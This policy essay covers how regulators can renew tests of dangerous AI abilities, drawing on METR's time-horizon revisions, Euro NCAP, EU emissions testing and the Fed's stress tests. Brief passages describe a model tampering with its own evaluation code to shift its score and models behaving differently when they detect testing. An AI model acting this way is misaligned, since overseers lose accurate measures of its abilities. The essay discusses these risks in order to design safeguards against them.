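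Every test will have some faults, so the regulator also needs a rule for how many it can accept. A workable rule is that reversing the result of every faulty task must not change the conclusion. Suppose the limit is 50% on a suite of 100 tasks, and a model scores 42%. If reviewers believe five correct answers were marked wrong, the model's score could be as high as 47%, which is still under the limit. With ten such answers it could be 52%, and the regulator would have to repair the test before relying on it.

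Developers could exploit such a standard by disputing one task after another to delay a decision, though this is limited because a complaint matters only if it could change the conclusion. The regulator could also impose temporary safeguards while it checks, with a fixed end date so that it has a reason to finish.

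## How to renew tests without losing comparability

A test that passes these checks will still expire, and its owner will then have to replace some or all of the tasks. Scores from before and after the change measure different things. Second Thoughts describes this problem across AI research, where harder benchmarks keep replacing saturated ones and nobody can track a long-term trend in the scores. A regulator needs that trend to judge how soon models will reach the next threshold.

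A regulator can keep most of the trend in scores by changing the test in stages and repeating some tasks each time. It also has to choose where the new tasks come from.

### Where fresh tasks come from

A test owner with a large pool of secret tasks can draw a different set for each round of testing. Rotation limits how often any one task passes through developers' servers. If each use carried a 2% risk of a leak, a task used to test 12 models would have a 22% chance of having leaked, against 6% for a task used to test three. But rotation doesn't make the tasks harder, which is one reason private test sets saturate too. Randomly drawn sets also differ in difficulty. If models' success rates vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, average scores on two sets of 100 tasks will typically differ by three or four points.

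Testers can also use problems that appeared after the developer collected its training data, such as newly reported software flaws. The model can't have memorised the answers, provided that testers block internet access and the developer truthfully reports when it stopped collecting data, including for later rounds of training. But the next model may have trained on those problems. A fair comparison of two models needs problems newer than both models' training data, and the supply depends on how many suitable ones have appeared since.

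A program can also generate tasks by rule. On a cyber range, it could change the machine names, the passwords and the location of each weakness before every run. Each task comes with a known answer, and the test's owner can make tasks harder by adding steps. However, a developer that works out the rule can generate its own practice set, which makes even new tasks predictable.

Adversarial collection produces hard tasks quickly. The test owner keeps only the submitted tasks that a strong current model fails. But models also fail broken tasks. Suppose writers submit 1,000 tasks, 50 of them faulty, and the model solves 90% of the sound ones. It fails 95 sound tasks and all 50 faulty ones, so over a third of the surviving tasks are broken. Some of the sound tasks survive only because the model failed them by chance, so the same model will score higher on a second run. The owner should therefore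 check every surviving task and give the model several attempts at each task during screening.

The owner of a test can retire tasks on a fixed schedule. If it replaces a quarter of them every three months, each task stays in use for a year and successive versions share three-quarters of their tasks. A fixed schedule will remove some hard tasks that still separate models well, so the owner should be able to keep a task longer if the results justify it. That requires good records. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes shared records of when testers have used each item, whether it is public and whether anyone has reported contamination.

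### Linking two versions through shared tasks

Exam boards have a similar problem, because they change the questions every year and still want to compare the results. One solution is common-item linking, in which two versions of an exam share some questions. The board uses the shared questions to compare the two groups of candidates, and from that it can work out how the other questions compare in difficulty.

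The calculation is easiest with odds. A model that solves 75% of a set of tasks has odds of 3 to 1, or simply 3. In the simplest form of item response theory,

odds of success = model's ability / task's difficulty

Suppose the owner of a 60-task test retires 40 tasks, keeps 20 and adds 40 new ones. Last year's model took the old version and this year's model takes the new one. The two figures marked "estimated" come from the link.

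| | 40 retired tasks | 20 shared tasks | 40 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 80% | 50% | 33% (estimated) |
| This year's model | 92% (estimated) | 75% | 60% |

This year's model is three times as able as last year's on this scale, because the odds of solving a shared task rose from 1 to 3. The totals alone would wrongly suggest that models had got worse, since last year's model solved 42 of its 60 tasks (70%) and this year's solved 39 of 60 (65%).

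If we set the ability of last year's model at 1, the shared tasks have a difficulty of 1 and the retired tasks have a difficulty of ¼. This year's model has an ability of 3 and odds of 1.5 on the new tasks, so the new tasks have a difficulty of 2, eight times that of the retired ones. Last year's model would have odds of ½ on the new tasks, a 33% success rate. A real analysis would estimate the difficulty of each task separately.

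Twenty shared tasks are too few to establish the threefold gain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 11, so the two models could be equally able. With 80 shared tasks, the interval narrows to between about 1.5 and 6. The shared tasks must also suit both models, because a task that both always solve doesn't help measure the difference between them.

Leaked answers can also distort the link. If this year's model were no better than last year's but had memorised the answers to half the shared tasks, it would score 75% on them, and the whole threefold gain would be false. The shared tasks therefore need more protection than the rest, even though they stay in use longest. The owner can repeat the calculation, leaving out one shared task at a time, to see whether a few of them account for the result.

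*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds that the simple method assumes a single underlying ability. If models learn to use tools, linking questions that test only knowledge will miss the improvement. The paper also notes that AI researchers have few models from which to estimate that ability. The datasets in OpenEval each cover 11 to 252 models.

Unlike exam boards, AI testers can give last year's model this year's test. This is better than linking because it doesn't depend on a few shared tasks. But it works only while the old model is available, so a regulator should ask developers to keep older models accessible to testers after withdrawing them from sale.

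### How METR's revisions moved its trend

METR's time horizon was meant to keep results comparable across different sets of tasks by using human working time as a common scale, but its estimates still shifted when the tasks changed.

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. That leaves 102 of the original tasks unchanged. METR generally edited or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat on them.

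When METR introduced its new task suite, it also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to AISI's Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Three models tested on the new suite got nearly the same results with both programs. METR concluded that most of the change in its published figures came from the new tasks and chance.

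| Model | Old suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 therefore rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Adding long tasks helped mainly by lowering the upper end of its interval from about 21 hours to 12.

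The trend became steeper because older models moved down and newer ones moved up. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or from about 4.6-fold growth a year to about 6.9-fold. Counting only from 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, or from roughly tenfold growth a year to 17-fold.

Yet the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available, and it kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Someone quoting METR in February 2026 could honestly have said either that the revision changed nothing or that it made progress look much faster.

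The new doubling times were within the old margins of error, but METR cautioned against relying too much on this. Those margins describe how far the result might move with an entirely different set of tasks, and many of the tasks were the same. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It concluded that it should define the mix it wants to measure.

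The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart of this series for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down. A regulator that had written a horizon into a rule would have an additional problem, because a three-hour threshold would have left out GPT-5 on the old suite and caught it on the new one, although the model was the same. The rule should name the test version, and the regulator should convert the threshold whenever the version changes.

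### A correction and five influential tasks

In March, METR found a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The fitting procedure penalized steepness, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the recent pace, which is small compared with the margins of error. But the 289 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, and the doubling times published in January, all predate METR's correction. Anyone who compared January's figures with later ones for newer models would have seen an apparent slowdown that was partly due to the correction.

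The choice of tasks changed the results more than the fitting did. About 15% of the tasks in version 1.1 are public, and METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five AI research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between none and half.

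A regulator would suspect contamination, since the problems were public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the scores are genuine, because Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of optimisation problem. Lee had noted that the model's 12 hours was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If GPT-5.2's figure stayed near six hours, the gain measured on the private tasks alone would be only about a fifth.

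The human completion times that keep scores comparable across versions are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours might take two. When estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest have usually been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25% to 40%, though METR warned against relying on the exact numbers. Each renewal adds more long tasks, so a regulator should spend its timing budget on them and keep a good number of them from one version to the next.

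Human time may also be an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, so nobody can tell from a score how big an improvement was.

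If Lewis is right, linking can't fix this, because it only carries the old scale over to the new test. A regulator can accept that for most purposes. A consistent ordering is enough to enforce a threshold, since the regulator only needs to know whether a model is above or below it. The regulator should be much more careful with claims that progress has doubled in speed, because those depend on the size of the steps on the scale.

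METR handled its revisions well in other respects. According to its time horizons page, it publishes its analysis code and data, keeps the old series beside the new one and maintains a dated list of changes. Fithian recommends reading the horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as suites add longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues included an appendix on diagnostics in METR's November update.

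### Tests that models write or repair

If language models could write good tests, a regulator could renew its suite as fast as models improved. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that generating questions with language models is more efficient than having people update a benchmark, but that researchers have questioned the quality of the results. It describes newer techniques, including automatic adjustment of difficulty, as promising but argues that they need to draw more on the science of measurement.

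METR's staff asked models to design whole evaluations and found that this was even harder for them. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

AI-written questions are also limited in difficulty, because a model that writes an answer key has to know the answers. It could probably solve the questions itself, and so could its successors. The exception is tasks that are easier to set than to solve. For example, a model can plant a flaw in a large program and record its location, and finding that flaw may be much harder. AI-written tasks therefore look most useful in cybersecurity, which is also the field where tests expire fastest.

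Models have done better at checking tests than at designing them, as reviews by Epoch AI and OpenAI showed. A regulator could use models to check tests now, with people confirming any problems the models find.

Letting a model work on its own test should involve more care. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure. It warned that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, could influence the system that measures its abilities.

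A model that helps maintain its own tests can distort the results without intending to. It might loosen a check while fixing a grader that keeps crashing, which would raise its score, or shorten runs to stop them from timing out, which would make it look less capable. People working to a release date may approve such changes without fully understanding them.

One defence is to rerun an older model after every repair. If its score moves by more than chance would explain, the repair has changed the test. METR made a similar comparison when it switched software. Rerunning an older model would miss a change that affects only the new model, so someone who didn't ask for the repair should also read the code. The simplest rule is that neither the model under test nor a closely related model may write, grade or repair the test.

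### Secret tasks and a firm's right to object

Renewing a test is expensive, so test owners want to keep the tasks in use secret for as long as they can. But a company that cannot release a model because of its result on a secret test will want to know what the model did, and a regulator that refuses to explain will probably end up in court. Bank supervisors face the same choice when they decide how much of a stress test to disclose.

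A regulator could follow Esposito and Zhang's principle of open procedures and protected questions by publishing how it chooses tasks, the harness and token budget, the scoring rule and the share of tasks that reviewers found faulty. It could also publish tasks as it retires them, so that outsiders can judge the quality of similar tasks still in use. METR partly follows this approach, keeping most tasks private and its analysis open. When it tests open-weight models, it uses only hosting companies that keep no record of the private tasks.

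With that much information, a company could challenge the test conditions or argue that the tasks don't represent the danger. It couldn't show that a particular answer was marked wrongly, which may be its best argument. To settle such disputes, the regulator and the company could jointly appoint a reviewer who sees the disputed tasks and transcripts and is bound to keep them confidential. The company would state its objection, for example that the grader rejected a valid method or that the model had refused the task. The reviewer would rule on the objection and publish the reasons without revealing the tasks.

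The company should also be able to demand a rerun on new tasks drawn from the pool, using the harness it prefers. If the result holds on tasks that nobody has disputed, arguments about individual questions matter much less. Linking also helps here, because it lets the regulator show that the second set was no harder or easier than the first.

Companies also keep evidence from the public. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November report by saying the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but the public is asked to accept a conclusion it can't check, as a company would be if it were judged by a secret test. In both cases, it would help to have a reviewer who is independent of both sides and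 can see all the evidence.

As a last resort, the regulator could show a company the disputed tasks and then retire them. This is manageable for ordinary tasks if the company may see only a few for each decision. With 12 models a year and five tasks shown for each, the regulator would lose 60 tasks a year from a pool of several hundred. But some cyber tasks are built on unpublished software flaws, and replacing five such flaws could cost half a million dollars, so the reviewer's ruling on these tasks should normally be final.

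## How other regulators revise their test protocols

Car regulators, like bank supervisors, have long experience with tests that companies learn to pass. Europe's crash-test programme changes its tests on a fixed schedule, while its American counterpart changes them at long, irregular intervals. The EU kept one laboratory test of cars' fuel use for about 25 years, although it grew steadily less realistic. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) designs a new hypothetical recession every year and calculates how large banks would fare in it.

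### Euro NCAP's three-year cycle

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crashes new cars and gives them up to five stars. It is an association of governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, and it has no power to keep an unsafe car off the market. It writes its own protocols, and independent laboratories carry out the tests.

Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997. In November 2022 it announced new procedures for 2026, 2029 and 2032, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Carmakers therefore had more than three years' notice of the direction of the 2026 changes, though not of every detail.

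Euro NCAP (2025) describes its 2026 revision as the largest since its overall rating began in 2009. The tests now cover four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. Autotrade.ie's *Updated Euro NCAP protocol to target post-crash safety of EV batteries* reports that each stage is scored out of 100 and that a car must reach a minimum score in each to earn a given star rating. A car therefore can't make up for weak crash protection with excellent driver aids. A test suite for AI could use the same rule, since an average can hide one dangerous ability among several harmless ones.

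Euro NCAP made the changes because cars, drivers' habits and roads had changed, and some of the changes respond to consumer feedback. For example, touchscreens, which can distract drivers, have become more common. A car now needs physical controls for the indicators, wipers, horn and emergency call to get a top rating, according to *Euro NCAP* by the European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit. The older tests had no way to penalise this hazard.

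Carmakers badly want five stars from Euro NCAP and know the criteria well in advance, so ratings tend to drift towards five stars between revisions as more new models are designed for the current tests. A revision makes the top rating harder to earn again, so buyers have to check the year before comparing two cars' stars. Exam boards avoid this problem by repeating some questions across exams (common-item linking), but Euro NCAP mainly needs to compare cars on sale at the same time.

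Strengthening a door to pass a side-impact test makes the door safer, but a car designed for the test may protect only people who resemble the test dummy. From 2026, Euro NCAP's frontal tests cover a wider range of bodies, including children and older people. Euro NCAP supplements full crashes with computer simulations and sled tests, which reproduce the forces of a crash without wrecking a whole car. Testers can then try many more variations than they could afford with full crashes alone.

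A smaller programme can share tests with a larger one without falling behind. ANCAP, the car safety programme for Australia and New Zealand, developed its 2026 protocols with Euro NCAP and has fixed them for three years, according to Smy in *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here*. Because ANCAP helped to write the tests, it can adopt them without delay.

Euro NCAP can move quickly partly because its ratings are voluntary. ETSC applauds the new protocols but warns that ratings can't replace legislation, and it wants the European Commission to use the protocols as a model for its next safety rules. It makes sense to try out a test in a rating before giving it legal force, because faults in the test do less damage when the result doesn't decide whether a car can be sold.

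### The slower American programme

The US New Car Assessment Program, known for its five-star ratings, is also a voluntary source of consumer information (Covington, *NHTSA Announces Pedestrian Safety-Focused Updates to the New Car Assessment Program*, 2024). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, runs the program, writes the test procedures and pays outside laboratories to do much of the testing. Its last overhaul of the star ratings took effect with the 2011 model year.

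In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to modernise its New Car Assessment Program. Three years later, NHTSA announced that it would start assessing how well cars protect pedestrians they hit, and would add four driver-assistance technologies: blind-spot warning, blind-spot intervention, lane-keeping assistance and automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. The changes were due to apply from the 2026 model year, and a roadmap set out further updates up to 2033.

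In April 2025 a group representing nearly all major carmakers complained that NHTSA had not published the pedestrian crash-test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). That September, as the 2026 model year was starting, NHTSA postponed the rating updates by a year. The new tests would begin nearly five years after the mandate from Congress.

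The carmakers' objection was reasonable, because they can't prepare for a test with no written procedure. But Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)* reports that the missing procedures were for the pedestrian crash tests, while the postponement also covered the driver-assistance technologies. NHTSA could perhaps have introduced the changes separately. Its ten-year roadmap gave carmakers plenty of warning, but the agency still didn't write the procedures on time.

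Cars with the new driver-assistance systems will get a checkmark on NHTSA's website, and the systems won't affect their star ratings. This keeps old and new star ratings comparable, but a car with none of the four systems can still get five stars. An AI regulator that added new tests but left its old score unchanged would face the same problem if everyone kept quoting the old score.

### The emissions test that stopped matching the road

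In Europe, a car's official carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions come from a laboratory test. From the early 1990s, this was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit, compared the test's results with drivers' actual fuel use, which is proportional to CO₂ emissions. It found that real emissions were on average about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and about 42% above them in 2015 (ICCT, 2016).

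The size of this gap determines how much of an official improvement is real:

road emissions = official emissions × (1 + gap)

*Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the campaign group Transport &amp; Environment, calculates that official laboratory emissions fell by 31% between 2000 and 2017, while the gap between official and road emissions grew from 9% to 42%. Road emissions therefore fell by only about 10% (0.69 × 1.42 / 1.09 = 0.90).

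Much of this was probably legal. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) points out that the NEDC was never designed to measure average fuel consumption. Carmakers appeared to be using the flexibility its rules allowed, and they had learned to do well on a test whose conditions stayed the same for decades.

The Volkswagen scandal broke in 2015 and mainly concerned nitrogen oxides, pollutants that harm people's lungs. Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions only while the test lasted. Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but a model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

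In 2017 the EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which experts from several countries had developed through the United Nations. Researchers were already discussing the new test in 2014, so it can't have originated with the 2015 diesel emissions scandal, although the scandal added pressure and Clean Energy Wire (2024) presents the change as a response to it. The EU also began requiring new models to pass a test on public roads, where equipment attached to the car measures its pollutants and software is much less able to recognise that a test is under way.

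The WLTP was a clear improvement. For cars built in 2018, the average gap was 7.7% under the new procedure and 32.7% under the old one (ICCT, 2024). An earlier ICCT analysis put the gaps at about 14% and 40%, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but both analyses found a large fall.

The gap then grew again, reaching 14.1% by 2022. Over those four years, official emissions fell by 7.3% but real emissions fell by only 2.3%, according to an ICCT press release, so over two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road. The gap grew by about 1.6 percentage points a year, compared with about 2.4 under the NEDC between 2001 and 2015. Even a much better test began to lose accuracy soon after its introduction.

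New cars in the EU now record their fuel consumption, and manufacturers and national governments report the data. The Commission uses it to track how well the WLTP represents real driving, according to the European Environment Agency. CarAdvice's *Real-world emissions 20 per cent higher than test results claim* reports that, in the first results, real consumption was more than 20% above official values. That figure includes plug-in hybrids, which ICCT analysed separately, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14.1%.

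### A new recession every year

The Fed's stress test estimates whether a large bank could survive a severe recession and keep lending. The first test, in 2009, covered 19 institutions during the financial crisis, and ten of them had to raise a total of $75 billion. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Fed to test the largest banks every year.

Fed staff write the scenario, a hypothetical recession, for its bank stress tests. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment reached 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The staff feed the scenario and detailed data from 32 banks into 21 models that the Fed runs itself. The models project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. They assume that a bank doesn't shrink during the recession, so a bank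 can't pass by planning to stop lending.

Since 2020 the results have also decided how much extra capital each bank must hold. Capital here means money from shareholders and retained profits, which can absorb losses, and the Fed expresses it as a percentage of the bank's assets after weighting them for risk. The extra requirement, called the stress capital buffer, is

buffer = starting capital − lowest projected capital + one year's planned dividends

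with a minimum of 2.5%. In the 2026 test, the banks' combined capital fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026). That is a drop of 1.6 percentage points before dividends, though individual banks' results differed widely.

For years, the timing of the Fed's stress test made it hard to game. The Fed took a snapshot of each bank's accounts on 31 December and announced the scenario by 15 February, too late for the bank to change the accounts under examination. For banks with large trading operations, the test also included a sudden market shock. The Fed applied it to their positions on a date that changed each year, so they couldn't easily adjust their trading for one known day.

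Some banks adapted anyway. In the late 2010s they bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like those in the Fed's scenarios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who worked on the 2009 test at the Treasury, describes them in his 2025 speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they were short-term, and renewing them in a real downturn would have been prohibitively expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

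### The dispute over disclosure

Until 2025 the Fed published the main features of its models but not the full equations. Banks complained that they couldn't tell why their capital requirements rose or fell. On 23 December 2024 the Fed said it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios, and bank trade groups sued it the same month.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that publishing the models could let academics, analysts and banks find mistakes in them, help banks plan their capital, and help investors judge banks' risks more accurately. Stephen Miran, a governor who supported the proposal, argued that the test had been "obscure since inception" and had never faced the scrutiny that public comment would bring, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

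Barr voted against the proposals, and his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) lists ten objections, three of which matter most for AI. First, banks could move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. Second, banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and stay quiet about whatever lowered them, so each round of comments would tend to weaken the test. Third, a long yearly consultation would stop the models from keeping up with new kinds of risk. Barr gives the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage companies whose stress test became a formula and missed their growing risks before the 2008 crisis.

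Barr also calculated that if the Fed had used the changes to three groups of models in 2024 or 2025, the banks would have looked about $115 billion better capitalised. The Fed expected a change to another model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because that model relies partly on banks' own estimates.

Part of his warning came true almost at once. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments before calculating new buffers (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 2026 test went ahead, but the Fed did not use the results to set new requirements. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze the buffers "at outdated levels".

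The Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The trade groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

The macro hedges weaken both sides' arguments a little. Secrecy did not prevent gaming, since banks gamed the test when they knew only the general character of the scenarios. Supervisors stopped them by looking at what they had bought. But full disclosure would show banks where else to look, and the Fed acknowledged that gaming would increase without trying to estimate by how much. In the consultation's favour, two provisions of the final framework came from public comments, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*.

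The final rules also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. The Fed expects its changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, reports 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A short calculation shows why averaging would do this. If x is a single year's result, the average changes from one year to the next by

(x₃ + x₂)/2 − (x₂ + x₁)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

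Without averaging, the change would be x₃ − x₂. If the yearly results vary independently by similar amounts, the averaged requirement changes about half as much.

Averaging test results over two years is reasonable for banks, whose risks usually change slowly, but it would be a mistake for AI. If the best models' scores on a test rose by 20 points a year, a two-year average would always be ten points too low.

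### The four programmes compared

| | Revision interval | Notice to firms | Who designs the test | What stays secret | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Three years | Over three years for the general plan | Euro NCAP | Very little | Voluntary rating |
| US NCAP | Irregular, with 16 model years between the last two overhauls | Nine months for driver assistance, then a year's delay | NHTSA | Very little | Voluntary federal programme, changed by official notice |
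| EU car emissions | About 25 years for the NEDC | At least three years for the WLTP | Experts working through the United Nations | Nothing in the laboratory cycle, but road tests vary | Condition for selling a car |
| Fed stress test | Scenarios every year, models as needed | Formerly about six weeks after the snapshot, now a draft for comment | Fed staff | Model equations until October 2025, now very little | Capital requirement based on a law |

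The two voluntary programmes can be open about their tests because a crash test is hard to pass without building a safer car. The emissions and bank tests are easier to pass without real improvement, and companies exploited them most. Tests of dangerous AI abilities are more like these than like crash tests, because a developer gains from a reassuring score whether or not its model is safe.

### Changing a test without changing the law

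All four programmes can change their tests without new legislation. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act requires the Fed to assess whether banks have enough capital to absorb losses in bad economic conditions, but lets the Fed decide how. The Fed sets out its principles for designing scenarios in a policy statement and chooses new numbers for them every year.

The EU separates the legal requirement from the test procedure more formally. Its main legislation requires approval before a carmaker can sell a new model, and the Commission sets out the technical procedure in subordinate regulations, which it can amend more easily. One of these regulations also contains the rules for collecting fuel data from cars. NHTSA changes its ratings by publishing a notice, and Euro NCAP simply publishes a new protocol.

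In a 2025 proposal, the Fed asked whether it should write its models into its regulations. Banks would then know exactly which rules applied, but the Fed would probably have to amend the regulations every time it changed a model.

An AI law could follow the more flexible pattern. It would describe the harm and the safeguards a dangerous model needs, and a technical annex would name the test, its version, the harness and the computing budget. The regulator could replace the annex without going back to the legislature.

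Public comment on each new test would be too slow. The Fed took 103 days to finalize its 2026 stress test scenarios, from the proposal on 24 October 2025 to the final version on 4 February 2026, while some public cyber benchmarks have lasted only about four weeks against the best agents. An AI regulator could instead consult once on its methods, such as how it chooses tasks and handles cheating, and then change the tasks as often as needed. In an emergency, it could replace the test first and take comments afterwards.

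To counter Barr's one-way ratchet, the regulator could also pay independent researchers to look for ways a test underestimates danger. Developers already have a reason to look for ways it overestimates danger.

The annex should also have an expiry date. When the Fed needed more time for its reforms, the old buffers stayed in force. For an AI test, it would be safer if, after the expiry date, a developer could no longer use its model's failure on the test as evidence that the model is below the threshold. The developer would then have to produce other evidence or apply the stronger safeguards, so both the developer and the regulator would have a reason to get the replacement ready.

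### What an AI regulator could copy

A published revision schedule is the easiest practice for AI regulators to copy, but Euro NCAP's three-year interval would be too long. At their recent growth rate, the time horizons METR measures would become 256 times as long in three years. Even the Fed's yearly cycle would allow more than a sixfold increase. A review every three months, with an extra one whenever a model comes close to a test's ceiling, would fit the lifetimes of recent tests better.

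NHTSA's experience suggests announcing a date for a new test only after staff have written and checked it. An AI regulator could also keep one approved replacement test in reserve.

The Fed's old order of events may be the most useful precedent. A regulator could require the developer to submit the final version of a model before anyone outside the test team sees the tasks. The developer would file a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number. The regulator could then open the test and later check the released weights against the hash. The developer could not have trained that version on the tasks, even if the regulator published them the next day.

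A reform reversed this order in the 2026 stress test. The Fed published draft scenarios in October 2025 but took its snapshot on 31 December, so banks had more than two months to adjust. For later years, it proposed moving the snapshot to 30 September, which would make room for the comment period and should also put the snapshot before the draft again.

The method has limits for AI. Developers can train their next model on any published tasks, so the regulator would need a new set each time, which is practical mainly for tasks that a program can generate. A developer could also improve the harness after seeing the tasks, but that matters less on a test of dangerous abilities, where better elicitation only makes the result more informative.

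Emissions regulators also have a regular measure of how far their test has drifted from reality, which most AI testers lack. An AI regulator could ask developers to report how often agents complete real tasks of a given length and compare this with what the test predicts, as METR's critics have done informally. For dangerous abilities, it would have to rely on the misuse that developers detect and the incidents they report. Those records would omit the attacks that developers miss, but if models repeatedly succeeded in real use at something they fail in the test, that would be a clear sign that the test is out of date.

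Barr's alternative for banks would also suit AI. He would stop using the stress test to set each bank's capital requirement and keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses, which would remove the legal grounds for publishing the models. To avoid lowering capital overall, he suggests a fixed requirement linked to trading risks for the most systemically important banks, some of which trade heavily. He thinks the existing 2.5% minimum is probably enough for most other banks. As vice chair, he had already run extra scenarios that set no capital requirements, including the failure of large nonbank financial firms. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, similarly wants the Fed to use the test to challenge banks' assumptions and press for corrections, according to 鲍.

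For AI, that would mean a basic set of safeguards for every frontier model, whatever its test scores, plus exploratory tests that the regulator can change freely and keep secret. The regulator would impose further requirements only in exceptional cases, after explaining its evidence to the company. The drawback is that some harmless models would have safeguards they don't need. Barr accepts a similar drawback for banks, since fixed requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely.

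### What does not carry over

Carmakers need years to design a new model and then sell it for several more, so three years' notice is reasonable. AI developers need much less time to prepare for a test, and much of what they could do with advance knowledge of the tasks would make the result less useful. They do need to know the test conditions in advance, especially how to give testers access to the model.

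Injury is also easier to define than a dangerous ability. Engineers can measure the force on a crash-test dummy's chest and compare it with the force that injures people. No equivalent measurement shows when a model gives someone enough help to make a biological weapon, and Anthropic has rewritten its own definitions as its models improved. Each revision of an AI test will therefore involve some argument about what the test should measure.

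A tested car stays much the same after it leaves the factory, although some cars now get software updates. An AI model's test result can become outdated even if neither the test nor the model changes, because users can give the model new tools or run many copies together. Banks are more like AI models in this respect because they can change their investments the day after the snapshot used to test them, which is one reason to test them every year.

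### Whether designing tests in-house made a difference

The Fed has the strongest in-house capacity of the four. Its staff can write a new scenario every year and run it on models that don't depend on the banks' own projections. They understood the test well enough not to be misled by the macro hedges. But this capacity did not keep the test current in 2026, when the buffers stayed frozen for legal and procedural reasons.

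NHTSA also designs its own tests, but it left its star ratings largely unchanged for well over a decade and then published its procedures late. Euro NCAP, which writes its own protocols and has outside laboratories run the tests, kept to its three-year timetable. The fixed timetable and the freedom to act without legislation probably explain more of the difference than who wrote the tests, although four programmes are too few to be sure.

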